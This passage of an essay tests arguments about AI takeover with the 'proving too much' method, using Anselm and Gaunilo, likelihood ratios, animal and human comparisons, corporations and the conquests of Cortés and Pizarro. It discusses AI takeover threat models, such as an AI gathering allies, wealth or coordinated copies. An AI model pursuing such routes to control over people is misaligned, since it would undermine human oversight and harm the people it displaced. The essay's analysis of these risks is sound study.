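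The prehistoric figures are even less reliable. Hanson's doubling time for hunters depends on two population estimates, 10,000 people around 2 million BC and half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Hanson placed the second estimate in the middle of its range, but depending on its true date, the doubling time could be anything from about 180,000 to 270,000 years. Kremer replies that random errors of this kind would make his pattern harder to find. That is true, but it doesn't hold for a bias that runs through the whole atlas, which he accepts would be more serious.

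Output and population are also poor measures of intelligence. Over the last 12,000 years, population has grown about two-thousandfold while people's innate ability has probably hardly changed. So when Kremer or Roodman finds a k above 1, we learn how growth responds to more people and accumulated technology, but not how it would respond to better minds.

Even with a perfect test of intelligence, k would depend on the scale. In chess, for example, a player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program gains 100 rating points a year, its rating grows linearly, so k is 0. But the ratio of its score to that of a fixed opponent grows by the same percentage every year, so k is 1 on that measure. Both descriptions are correct. Intelligence has no natural unit, as people and grain do, so anyone who says that it grows linearly or explosively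 has to say first what they are measuring.

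## Testing whether an argument proves too much

People can agree on everything early humans did and still disagree about what follows from it. Each side in the AI debate accuses the other of proving too much, which means using reasoning that would also prove something known to be false. The test for this fault is easier to learn from disputes unrelated to AI.

Much of the current use of the phrase comes from Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), a short post by the blogger Scott Alexander. His example is the argument that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot. Alexander explained in the comments that the fallacy is making an argument that proves too much, and that pointing this out is a legitimate technique. He was correcting the post's first sentence, which reads as if the objection were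 the fallacy.

He likes the technique because it is fast. A debater can state a bad argument in one sentence, and an opponent may need ten minutes to explain what is wrong with it. By using a parallel case, the opponent can answer in seconds, before anyone has found the faulty step.

The idea is much older than the post. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi (2013) collects definitions from nineteenth-century textbooks of logic and rhetoric, including one from 1879 that quotes the saying "he that proves too much, proves nothing".

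### The steps of the test

Applied to the argument about atheism, the test goes like this:

1. Write the argument as a general rule. Here the rule is that nobody should disbelieve in a thing that nobody can disprove.
2. Find other cases that the rule covers, such as Bigfoot.
3. Check whether the rule's conclusion is false in any of them. Most people think it is perfectly reasonable to disbelieve in Bigfoot.
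4. If the conclusion is false there, look for a difference that excuses the case. It has to be a difference that matters to the reasoning. God would be more important than Bigfoot, for example, but that has no bearing on whether people may disbelieve in what they can't disprove.
5. If there is no such difference, reject the rule or weaken it.

Writing the rule takes the most judgment, because the same argument can fit several rules. A fair rule is the narrowest one that still explains why the conclusion is supposed to follow. "Nobody should disbelieve in God if nobody can disprove God" is too narrow, because it covers only one case and gives no reason for its conclusion. No other case can count against it. "People should believe everything they hear until somebody disproves it" is easy to refute, but the person making the argument never said it.

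Anyone who weakens a rule to avoid an objection also has to check that the argument still reaches its original conclusion. Suppose the speaker now says only that nobody can be certain a thing doesn't exist if nobody can disprove its existence. This is plausible for both God and Bigfoot, so the Bigfoot objection no longer works. But an atheist doesn't have to claim certainty, so the weaker rule no longer shows that you can't be an atheist.

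### Gaunilo's island

The best-known use of the test is over 900 years old. In 1078 the monk Anselm, later Archbishop of Canterbury, defined God as a being than which no greater can be conceived, and argued from this definition alone that God exists. Gaunilo, a monk at Marmoutier in France, replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* compares the two arguments premise by premise. In simplified form, they are:

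| Step | Anselm's argument | The island argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People understand the words "a being than which no greater can be conceived", so the being exists at least in their minds. | People understand the words "an island than which no greater island can be conceived", so the island exists at least in their minds. |
| 2 | It would be greater if it also existed in reality. | It would be greater if it also existed in reality. |
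| 3 | If it existed only in the mind, people could therefore conceive of a greater being, which contradicts the description. | If it existed only in the mind, people could therefore conceive of a greater island, which contradicts the description. |
| 4 | So the being exists in reality. | So the island exists in reality. |

Nobody can discover an island with this argument. Gaunilo and Anselm's *In Behalf of the Fool* contains both the objection and the reply. In it, Gaunilo writes that if a man seriously offered him this proof, he wouldn't know whether the man was the greater fool for offering it or he was for accepting it. The two arguments have the same form, so anyone who wants to defend Anselm's has to find a step that is true of God but false of the island.

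Anselm answered that his reasoning applied only to the greatest conceivable being, and promised to give the lost island to anyone who could apply it to anything else. An island has a beginning and is made of parts, so people can conceive of its not existing, but he thought they could not conceive of the greatest conceivable being not existing. The difference may be real, but none of the steps in the table mentions beginnings or parts, so Anselm was offering a new argument. Adams (1971) finds two new arguments in the reply and thinks at least one is better than the original. He takes the island example to show that Anselm's original assumptions need to be modified, if not rejected. The test helped even Anselm's side, because it led him to a better argument.

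The philosopher Alvin Plantinga found a difference that does matter to the original argument. *Biting Gaunilo's Bullet* (Sutton, 2015) quotes him as writing that most of the qualities that make an island great "have no intrinsic maximum". However many palm trees an island has, it could have more. The phrase "the greatest conceivable island" would then make no more sense than "the largest number". Knowledge does have a maximum, which is knowing everything. If Plantinga is right, step 1 is true of God but false of the island.

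Philosophers still argue about this. Brian Garrett replied in 2013 that a perfect island would have the ideal size and the ideal number of coconuts, rather than as many as possible. Danielyan objected in *On behalf of St Anselm* that no size is ideal in itself, because an island that suits 10 inhabitants is wrong for 10,000, and we can always imagine a greater island that suits one more. This objection works only if an island for 10,001 people is greater than an island for 10,000, which Garrett need not accept. *Ideally sized islands* (2017) avoids the question of size by defining an ideal island as one whose good qualities are in the ideal ratio. Dell'Agostino argued in *Plantinga, Coherence, and Gaunilo’s Lost Island in advance* (2024) that the greatest possible island is as coherent an idea as the greatest possible being.

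Plantinga's objection may rule out the island example, but it doesn't save Anselm's argument, because critics can choose another example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the score on a test that has a maximum. Nobody can conceive of a score above 100 out of 100, so Plantinga's objection doesn't apply. Yet by Anselm's reasoning such a score must exist in reality, so somebody must have got full marks, however hard the test was. A defender could reply that existing in reality makes a being greater but not a score, but would then need a reason for this difference that people who don't already believe in God could accept.

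### How the test differs from reductio ad absurdum

In a reductio ad absurdum, we assume a claim is true, derive something impossible from it, and conclude the claim is false. Suppose, for example, that there is a smallest positive fraction. Half of it is a smaller positive fraction, so there can't be a smallest one.

Testing whether an argument proves too much is a reductio of the rule behind the argument rather than of its conclusion. It therefore establishes less than an ordinary reductio, such as the proof that there is no smallest positive fraction. Even if Gaunilo's island refutes Anselm's argument for God's existence, it doesn't show that God doesn't exist.

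The test also doesn't identify the faulty step. Mizrahi distinguishes three things people may mean when they say an argument proves too much: that its conclusion follows from its premises but at least one premise is false, that its premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, or that its premises give the conclusion some support without settling it. Philosophers disagree about which fault Anselm's argument has. Immanuel Kant's diagnosis was that existence isn't a property that things can have or lack, but this is controversial. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure that such arguments are bad than to say exactly what is wrong with them.

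Showing which step of an argument is wrong is a better objection than offering a parallel case. Parallel cases are most useful when an argument's assumptions are vague, as they are in Anselm's.

### When an argument claims only probability

One counterexample refutes a claim that something is always true, but many arguments claim only that something is likely. A commenter on Alexander's post imagines a father who tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Another commenter replies that criminals are presumably bad influences more often than other people. If so, the boyfriend's criminal record is still evidence that he is a bad influence, even though King had one too.

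For an argument of this kind, we need to compare how often the rule applies when its conclusion is false with how often it applies when its conclusion is true. Suppose a buyer sees a brown stain on the ceiling of an old house and infers that the roof leaks. A surveyor has records of 25 similar houses. All 5 with leaking roofs had a stain, but so did 15 of the 20 with sound roofs, because condensation also stains ceilings.

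The likelihood ratio is the chance of a stain if the roof leaks, divided by the chance of a stain if it doesn't:

(5/5) ÷ (15/20) = 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33

Before seeing the ceiling, the buyer should think there is a 20 per cent chance of a leak, because 5 of the 25 roofs leaked. To update this figure, we turn it into odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. We then multiply by the likelihood ratio and turn the result back into a probability:

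- Odds before seeing the stain: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25
- Odds after seeing it: 0.25 × 1.33 ≈ 0.33
- Probability after seeing it: 0.33 ÷ (1 + 0.33) ≈ 0.25

The stain raises the chance of a leak from 20 to 25 per cent. Counting the houses also gives 25 per cent, since 5 of the 20 with stains had leaks. The buyer's argument therefore supports its conclusion, but only slightly.

It would have done much more if fewer sound houses had stains:

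| Sound houses with a stain, out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a leak, given a stain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 83% |
| 5 | 4 | 50% |
| 15 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 20 | 1 | 20% |

The argument in the first row is strong even though it has a counterexample. In the last row, the buyer learns nothing from the stain because every house has one. So testing an argument about probability requires counting the cases where the rule fails, not just finding one. The percentages are also rough because there are only 25 houses.

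The likelihood ratio and the starting probability have to come from the same set of cases, because mixing sets can distort the result. Suppose the surveyor adds 80 houses from a desert, all with sound roofs and clean ceilings. Now only 15 of 100 sound houses have stains, and the likelihood ratio rises to 6.7. A buyer who combined this ratio with the old starting probability of 20 per cent would put the chance of a leak at about 63 per cent. But only 5 of the 105 roofs now leak, so the starting probability falls to about 4.8 per cent, and the answer is 25 per cent again.

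### How people misuse the test

People can easily call a conclusion absurd when it is only unwelcome. In 1792 the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by arguing that similar reasoning would give rights to animals. He expected his readers to find this ridiculous, but many people now think that animals do have some rights. When an argument leads to a surprising conclusion, we can either accept the conclusion or reject a premise. *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains the philosophers' saying about this choice, "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens". Modus ponens is reasoning from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". Modus tollens is reasoning from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". The test works only if both sides already agree that B is false. An 1857 definition that Mizrahi quotes includes this condition, requiring a further conclusion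 that neither side admits to be true.

Another mistake is to choose a comparison that differs in the respect that matters. Alexander's Bigfoot example is open to this objection. A commenter beneath the post points out that people can test reports of Bigfoot by examining footprints and hair samples, but can't test for God in a similar way. If a thorough search could show that no giant apes live in the forests of North America, a rule about things nobody can disprove doesn't cover Bigfoot. An invisible creature that leaves no traces would be a better comparison. Another commenter dislikes the test because the honest answer to it is often a subtle distinction, which sounds like an excuse to an audience. A bad comparison can therefore take much longer to answer than to make, like the bad arguments Alexander wanted to defeat.

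People also restate a modest argument as a universal rule and then refute the rule. Suppose a doctor tells a patient with a fever and a stiff neck to go to hospital, because together they can be a sign of meningitis. The patient replies that by this logic everyone with a fever should go to hospital, which leaves out the stiff neck. Anselm made a similar complaint about Gaunilo, who had described God as the being greater than all others. Anselm had written "than which a greater cannot be conceived", and he insisted that his proof depended on those words. He was right that Gaunilo had misquoted him, but this doesn't answer the island argument, because critics can rewrite it in Anselm's own words, as in the table above.

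Finally, a claim can be true even if an argument for it is bad. Rejecting a conclusion because the reasoning behind it is faulty is a mistake that logicians call the argument from fallacy. Suppose somebody says that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves. This proves too much, since some husbands beat their wives, and few people conclude that marriage is wrong. Slavery is still wrong, but for much better reasons, such as that slaves can't leave. Gaunilo rejected Anselm's argument but still believed in God, and he praised the rest of Anselm's book. *Good and Real*, quoted in a comment on Alexander's post, argues that to show a conclusion is false, we need a separate argument for the opposite conclusion.

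The same holds for probabilities. If every house has a stained ceiling, the buyer's argument fails, but the chance of a leak goes back to 20 per cent, not to zero. Someone who believed in the leak only because of the stain should become much less confident, but someone who had also seen water dripping into the attic has no reason to change their mind.

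## Applying the test to arguments that greater intelligence brings control

The argument from human dominance depends on a general rule that the more intelligent party gains control. Its supporters infer this rule from the case of humans and chimpanzees. We can test it on other pairs where one party is more intelligent and we already know which one gained control.

### Animals

In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, gjm considers what we would expect to see in nature if greater intelligence brought control. Cleverer animals would be safe from less clever ones, or would wipe out those that threatened them, or the cleverest species in an area would run the ecosystem. He knows of no such pattern, though he is not an expert and asks readers to correct him. Chimpanzees still lose fights with leopards. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists gaps in the argument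 that superhuman AI threatens human survival, adds that elephants do not rule gnats.

Chimpanzees sometimes have a large effect on less clever animals. At Ngogo in Uganda, they hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the local population collapsed. But this hardly counts as control, because the chimpanzees ran down their own food supply.

The human case gives little support to the rule that a more intelligent species controls a less intelligent one. Suppose we rank ten species by intelligence, with humans at the top, and that humans control the other nine while no other species controls anything. The rule then holds in 9 of the 45 possible pairs, or 20 per cent, and fails in the other 36. Since all nine successes involve humans, they are really a single success.

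A defender of these arguments can reply that only a large gap in intelligence brings control. But a chimpanzee's brain is about a thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, while ours is only about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Brain weight is a poor measure of intelligence, so this comparison doesn't refute the reply. Still, the defender needs another measure, on which the step from chimpanzee to human is bigger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee, and a reason for choosing it besides the fact that humans gained control.

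A commenter on gjm's essay gives a reason why the cleverer side can lose. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose a driver loses 1 point for swerving and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If one driver has visibly thrown away the steering wheel, the other can only choose between losing 1 point and losing 100, so a rational driver swerves. The driver without a wheel wins without having to outthink the other. Similarly, people keep away from beehives because a honeybee will sting them even though it usually dies as a result. The cleverer party can sometimes change the game, as people did by making beekeeper's suits, but chimpanzees have found no equivalent protection against leopards.

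So the rule is false of animals in general, and its defenders have to say what is different about humans.

### Clever people

If intelligence brought control, the most intelligent people should be in charge. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. About one person in 44 scores that high, or more than seven million people in the United States, and this group does not run the country. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than average. Grace also notes that people often get rich by displaying their intelligence, as novelists and comedians do, and less often by using it to make decisions about the world, as engineers do. She admits that this may only reflect which jobs pay a few stars enormous sums.

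In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls running into the same problem when he told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, physicists ought to be running the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He may well be right, though he offers examples rather than measurements.

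Defenders of the rule usually answer that comparing people can't show what a very large gap in intelligence would do, because the cleverest human is only a little cleverer than the average one.

Grace doubts that people are so alike, and uses chess ratings as evidence. Vinding gives fuller figures. A beginner is rated around 300, the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and estimates for the best possible machine are around 3600. By these figures, Carlsen at his peak was about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below the best possible machine. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997.

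These figures support Grace's argument less than they seem to. A gap of 700 points is small on this scale, but Carlsen would score fewer than 2 points in 100 games against such a machine. The ceiling is also uncertain, since the best programs already reach about 3600 on lists that rate computers only against one another. And chess ratings measure skill, much of which comes from study. Two equally intelligent people can be 1500 points apart if only one has spent ten years on the game. So we still don't know how wide the human range of intelligence is.

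The reply is therefore still tenable, but it limits the rule to very large gaps in intelligence, and nobody can say how large. Anyone who says that differences between people are too small to bring control has to accept that an AI slightly cleverer than the cleverest person would not gain control through its intelligence either.

A commenter on Patel's essay argues that a brilliant physicist may be hopeless with people and a president may have no idea what physics makes possible, but one AI could have both kinds of ability and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Such an AI would be formidable, but the reason to fear it would be a combination of abilities and numbers that no human has had, so the argument no longer relies on the rule.

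### Whether human success comes from individual intelligence

Patel also suggests that intelligence may give power to a society rather than to the clever people in it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who claims that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. Trevithick illustrates the idea better than the national figures do, because many of those figures come from small or unrepresentative samples, and richer countries can afford the schooling that raises scores.

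Grace makes a similar argument with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage came from intelligence, but mostly other people's. The Polar Inuit, who could not reinvent the kayak, are a real example of how much people depend on inherited knowledge.

Grace then asks whether intelligence at least gives a great advantage among people who share the same inheritance. She thinks it doesn't, because geniuses today live much like everybody else. A woman twice as clever as her neighbours doesn't get a phone twice as good, though she may earn more and so buy a little more of the same technology they buy.

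Grace's main example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. If 100,000 people worked for three years, the work came to 300,000 person-years. A machine that could do the work of 100 people would need 3,000 years to finish it alone, and a thousand such machines would need three years. So a machine somewhat cleverer than a person can't match what a society does, but a large number of them might, and Grace says her argument leaves this possibility open.

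She explains in a footnote that not all work adds up like this. If several people can solve mathematical problems at difficulty level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve one either. The first machine to do it passes the best mathematician and the whole species at the same moment. Building a factory is mostly work that adds up, while proving a theorem often isn't. How far one very intelligent agent could get by itself depends on which kind of work matters more for gaining control, and human history is mostly evidence about work that adds up.

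Grace also asks why intelligence should outweigh other advantages, such as money, allies and legal rights. Suppose people own 99 per cent of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1 per cent. If the ratio of the AI systems' wealth to people's wealth rises by 5 per cent a year, the two will be equal after about 94 years. If instead the law forbids machines to own anything, and their human owners keep the proceeds, the AI systems will never catch up. In this example, greater intelligence brings control only if it makes resources grow faster and the more intelligent party can keep them.

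### Corporations

Grace tests the whole case for AI danger by putting corporations in the place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people want. They can also do things no individual can, such as build an airliner. If such abilities and imperfect goals were enough to take control of the future from humans, corporations should be on their way to doing so. People have real complaints about corporations, but few expect them to end humanity.

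There may be good reasons to exempt corporations from the argument. They consist of people, who can restrain them, and they may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace argues that anyone who relies on such a reason has to add it to the original argument and then show that it doesn't exempt AI systems too.

The East India Company came close to what the argument predicts. It conquered and governed much of India, so corporations can gain control. But it relied on a private army, money and local allies, and the British government was able to take over its territories in 1858.

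Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Grace on Twitter that humans can't be stacked into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, people would have to give those corporations the right values too. He therefore accepts the alarming conclusion for a truly superintelligent corporation but denies that any exists. A 1999 chess game supports him. Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, with several strong young players advising them. Adding people increased the amount of thinking the team did without making it better than his.

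But Soares's reply weakens the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely by pooling work and passing on the results, which corporations also do well. If pooled work doesn't make a corporation superintelligent, it is hard to count the pooled work of the human species as evidence of what superior intelligence does. Pooling does depend on the human brain, but chimpanzees still lost to a species that could combine its efforts, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a single mind that merely thinks better.

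Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, give a different explanation for why corporations have not taken control of the world. Even a company with 100,000 employees contains only about one person in 80,000. Its employees only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate, and it has no clear way of becoming more powerful than everybody else. By contrast, they argue, AI developers will keep building more capable systems, because many of the things people want are very hard to achieve and competitors keep making them harder. For example, an AI will find it harder to win an election for one party once the other party has an AI too. Jenner and Treutlein expect developers to continue until some system is able to overpower humanity.

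This difference is relevant and answers Grace's comparison, but it changes the argument. The argument now depends on a forecast that AI will become more capable than all of humanity, faster than people can improve their defences. The rule is now only that a party with its own aims gains control if it is more capable than everyone else put together. That is close to true by definition, so the example of chimpanzees isn't needed to establish it.

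### A rule with a threshold

Another way to repair the rule is to say that intelligence brings control only when one party has crossed some threshold and the other hasn't. gjm proposes roughly this when he suggests that humans differ in kind from other animals. Commenters on his essay suggest candidates for the threshold, including being able to accumulate knowledge over generations and to make weapons better than other animals' natural ones. Language is another obvious candidate.

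With language and cumulative culture as the threshold, the repaired rule does much better:

| Pair | Who is past the threshold | Should this bring control? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans and chimpanzees | Humans | Yes | Humans gained control |
| Chimpanzees and leopards | Neither | No | Neither gained control |
| Very clever and average people | Both | No | The clever did not take over |
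| Corporations and individuals | Both | No | Mostly no takeover |
| AI systems and humans | Both | No | Not yet known |

The last row is difficult because the repaired rule no longer predicts that AI will control us. AI systems already use language and learn from what people have written, but humans have passed the same threshold. The conclusion that AI will control us therefore requires another threshold that humans have not passed.

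We can't tell from crossing one threshold whether there is another. Ice warmed from −20 °C to 20 °C changes suddenly once, when it melts, and the water will change again at 100 °C, when it boils. Dry ice, which is frozen carbon dioxide, also changes suddenly when it turns straight into gas at about −78 °C, but no later change of state follows under ordinary conditions. Someone who had seen only the first change in each case would need to know something about water and carbon dioxide to predict whether another would follow.

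If human dominance is equally likely whether or not a second threshold exists, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was when every house had a stained ceiling. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a second threshold before considering chimpanzees should still think so afterwards. The human case is evidence against the view that greater ability always brings gradual benefits, because it shows that an abrupt difference is possible. But gjm writes that he has seen no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident of a second threshold, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't provide such a reason.

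### Whether the human level is special

Some believers in an intelligence explosion place the next threshold at the human level. Walsh (2016) doubts this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He describes human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. He also asks which human level is supposed to matter, since it could be that of the average person or of the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that we are close relatives of the apes, and Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special either.

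Walsh's argument from history would also imply that there was nothing special about the step from apes to humans, but only humans have cities and spacecraft. Copernicus and Darwin corrected particular mistakes, and their successes don't make it unlikely that humans are unusual in other ways.

Walsh has a better reply to the argument that the human level is special because humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. He objects that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. People may be clever enough to build a machine that surpasses them, but that machine may not be clever enough to start a runaway process. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, so he doubts only that a runaway process would follow. He also allows that some other level might be a tipping point. That seems right on this evidence, because the lack of a reason to put a threshold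 at the human level doesn't rule out a higher one.

Vinding gives a positive reason to doubt that AI could stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. Humans went from having no theories to having theories that explain most of what happens around them. A more intelligent being could predict the positions of the planets better than we do, but our predictions are already very accurate. Biologists could discover evolution by natural selection only once. Likewise, the step from no cumulative technology to some can be taken for the first time only once.

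Vinding also argues that humans have the concepts to understand a smarter agent, which chimpanzees never had. He quotes Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can think abstractly, and they have sciences of minds in general. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who takes the extreme case of a computer built around an entire star. People can already calculate limits on how much computing it could do, and they know that messages between two such computers could not travel faster than light. Game theory offers some idea of how programs inside it might compete.

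This does set humans apart from chimpanzees, but understanding what an opponent wants is not enough to stop it. A beginner playing Carlsen knows the rules, knows that Carlsen wants to checkmate him, and can predict the result, but he can't predict how Carlsen will do it. Knowing the speed of light would help about as little against a more intelligent adversary. Yudkowsky's example of an air conditioner in 1517 also shows that people who can think abstractly may still lack the concept they need. A patient teacher could have taught it to them, though not to a chimpanzee, but an adversary has no reason to teach them.

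Other steps from zero to one are also easy to find. People take 20 or 30 years to become experts, and nobody can copy a trained surgeon's mind into a thousand bodies, while an AI system can copy itself in minutes. That step may or may not matter as much as language did. Vinding is right that the step he describes can't be repeated, but this doesn't show that no others remain. His argument works better against the idea that AI would be incomprehensible to us than against the idea that it would be too strong.

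### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The threshold version says nothing about how one human society can conquer another, since both are past the threshold. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that such conquests matter for AI. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he was answering people who thought that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. One reason for thinking so is that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't conquer the world. Kokotajlo's counterexamples are three small European forces of the early sixteenth century, with figures that he took from Wikipedia:

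| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, larger still | Ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Began | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European force | About 500 men and 13 horses at first | 168 men | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 by 1521 | Some Inca generals and their forces | Local forces in many battles |
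| Disease among opponents | Smallpox during the war | An epidemic before he arrived | No important part |
| Advantage in weapons | Steel, horses, cannon | Steel, horses, guns | Better ships and some better guns |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. Pizarro did much the same to the Inca emperor after promising to come in peace. Afonso had a narrower aim, which was to seize the ports that controlled trade. He failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo overstates his success by saying he had completed the plan by 1513. He still conquered a great deal with very few men.

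Disease was the main point of dispute. In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett objected that Old World diseases, especially smallpox, had destroyed the American societies, and that European skill and weapons had little to do with it. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro's invasion, and their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro encountered. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans failed to conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria.

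Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Even if it cut the strength of the American empires by 90 per cent, he argued, the invaders had still conquered a region 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine people in ten doesn't keep a tenth of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders or bring in the harvest. He is right that the arithmetic is too simple. But Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found his most important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs, so disease can't explain those first steps. Disease probably had more effect on how complete the conquests were. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three histories, though he was judging his own argument.

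When Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in May 1521, local allies provided nearly all of his soldiers. He had about 1,000 Spaniards, at most about 1 per cent of his army. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as largely diplomatic. A conqueror persuades people to obey him by looking like the side that others will join, and each victory brings more allies for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled eight times would have 128,000 members, so its initial size matters less than whether it can keep doubling.

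The allies had their own aims. The Tlaxcalans had long resented Tenochtitlan and could reasonably have seen its fall in 1521 as their own victory, won with Spanish help. The Spaniards also left many local rulers in place and collected tribute through them, so at first they controlled less than maps of their empire show. Pizarro's successors did not fully control Peru until 1572.

Opinions differ about how much the Spaniards' weapons mattered. Kokotajlo points out that their guns took about two minutes to reload, that they mostly fought with swords, and that many of them exchanged metal armour for Aztec cloth. A military historian quoted beneath his post considers the Spaniards' advantage overwhelming, but attributes it more to horses, steel and disciplined formations than to guns. He thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. The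 two views are partly compatible. Swords could give the Spaniards a great advantage in each fight, but Cortés still needed allies to hold down several million people with a force of 500.

The three cases also come from a search for successes. Kokotajlo says he predicted that a third conqueror would exist and then found Afonso, which is better than choosing all three in advance, but a search for failures would have found many. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and four came back alive. He had much the same technology as Cortés but found no empire to capture and no comparable allies. The successes show that a small group can win, but not how often. The surviving accounts are also biased. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war, and the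 men who wrote them had good reason to exaggerate their cleverness.

Kokotajlo does think cunning was important, since the conquerors kept judging correctly whom they could trust, betray or frighten. But he attributes this to experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for a century, the Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. None of this requires greater intelligence, and there is no good reason to think that the Spaniards, whose leader Pizarro couldn't read, had better brains than the Aztecs or the Incas. Their advantages were accumulated knowledge, steel, horses and luck.

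Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's superior intelligence might make up for its lack of experience. It might, but this is a guess, and the conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas give no evidence for it. They are good evidence that greater numbers and wealth don't by themselves keep humans safe, since the Aztecs and the Incas had both. But the conquests don't support the rule that intelligence brings control, because the winners weren't the more intelligent side.

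## Applying the test to arguments that intelligence is not enough

Sceptics about AI takeover also rely on general rules, which we can test against human history. Humans did gain control over much of the world, so if a sceptic's reasoning would have ruled that out in advance, the reasoning is flawed. Yudkowsky uses this test repeatedly in MIRI's reply to Chollet. He thinks anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees.

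Most of these arguments come in two versions. In the strong version, intelligence can't bring control because it depends on something else, such as experiments or inherited knowledge. In the weak version, waiting for these only slows intelligence down. Humans depended on experiments and inherited knowledge too, so their success counts against the strong version but not the weak one.

### The long delay before humans gained control

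Chapman is right that a species with brains like ours controlled little for a long time, but it doesn't follow that a very intelligent AI would control little too. That inference relies on the rule that if agents have been intelligent for a long time without gaining much control, their intelligence won't bring them control. A hundred thousand years ago, *Homo sapiens* was already about 200,000 years old and had no known lead over the Neanderthals. Somebody applying the rule then would have wrongly concluded that the species would never control much.

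A sceptic could answer that people gained control only after they accumulated enough knowledge, and limit the rule to agents who lack that knowledge. The narrower rule is much more plausible, but it doesn't cover an AI that has learned from human libraries.

The Neanderthals are better evidence for the sceptic. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they lived for hundreds of thousands of years without controlling much. So large brains and plenty of time don't guarantee control, although nobody knows what the Neanderthals would have done if *Homo sapiens* hadn't arrived.

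In the weaker version of the argument, control came late because people had to wait for more knowledge, larger populations or a steadier climate. This fits both the delay and what came after it. But we can't take the 290,000 years that *Homo sapiens* went without farming and expect an AI to wait as long. It depends on what people were waiting for, as some invented figures for AI show:

| What the delay depended on | What humans needed | What an AI starting from nothing would need |
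| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate | 290,000 years | 290,000 years |
| Generations of learners | 11,600 generations of 25 years | 32 years, if a generation takes a day |
| Total years of thinking | 145 billion, with half a million people alive on average | 1,450 years, with a million copies thinking 100 times as fast |

No developer would make an AI start from nothing, so none of these figures is a forecast. But the delay implies that a new kind of intelligence may exist for some time before it brings control, so if it achieves little at first, that doesn't mean it always will.

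### Waiting for experiments

Another argument is that nobody can learn about the world just by thinking. Pinker wrote in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. If so, an AI that thinks a million times faster than we do might still learn at about our speed, because the plants and patients in its experiments would respond no faster than they do in ours.

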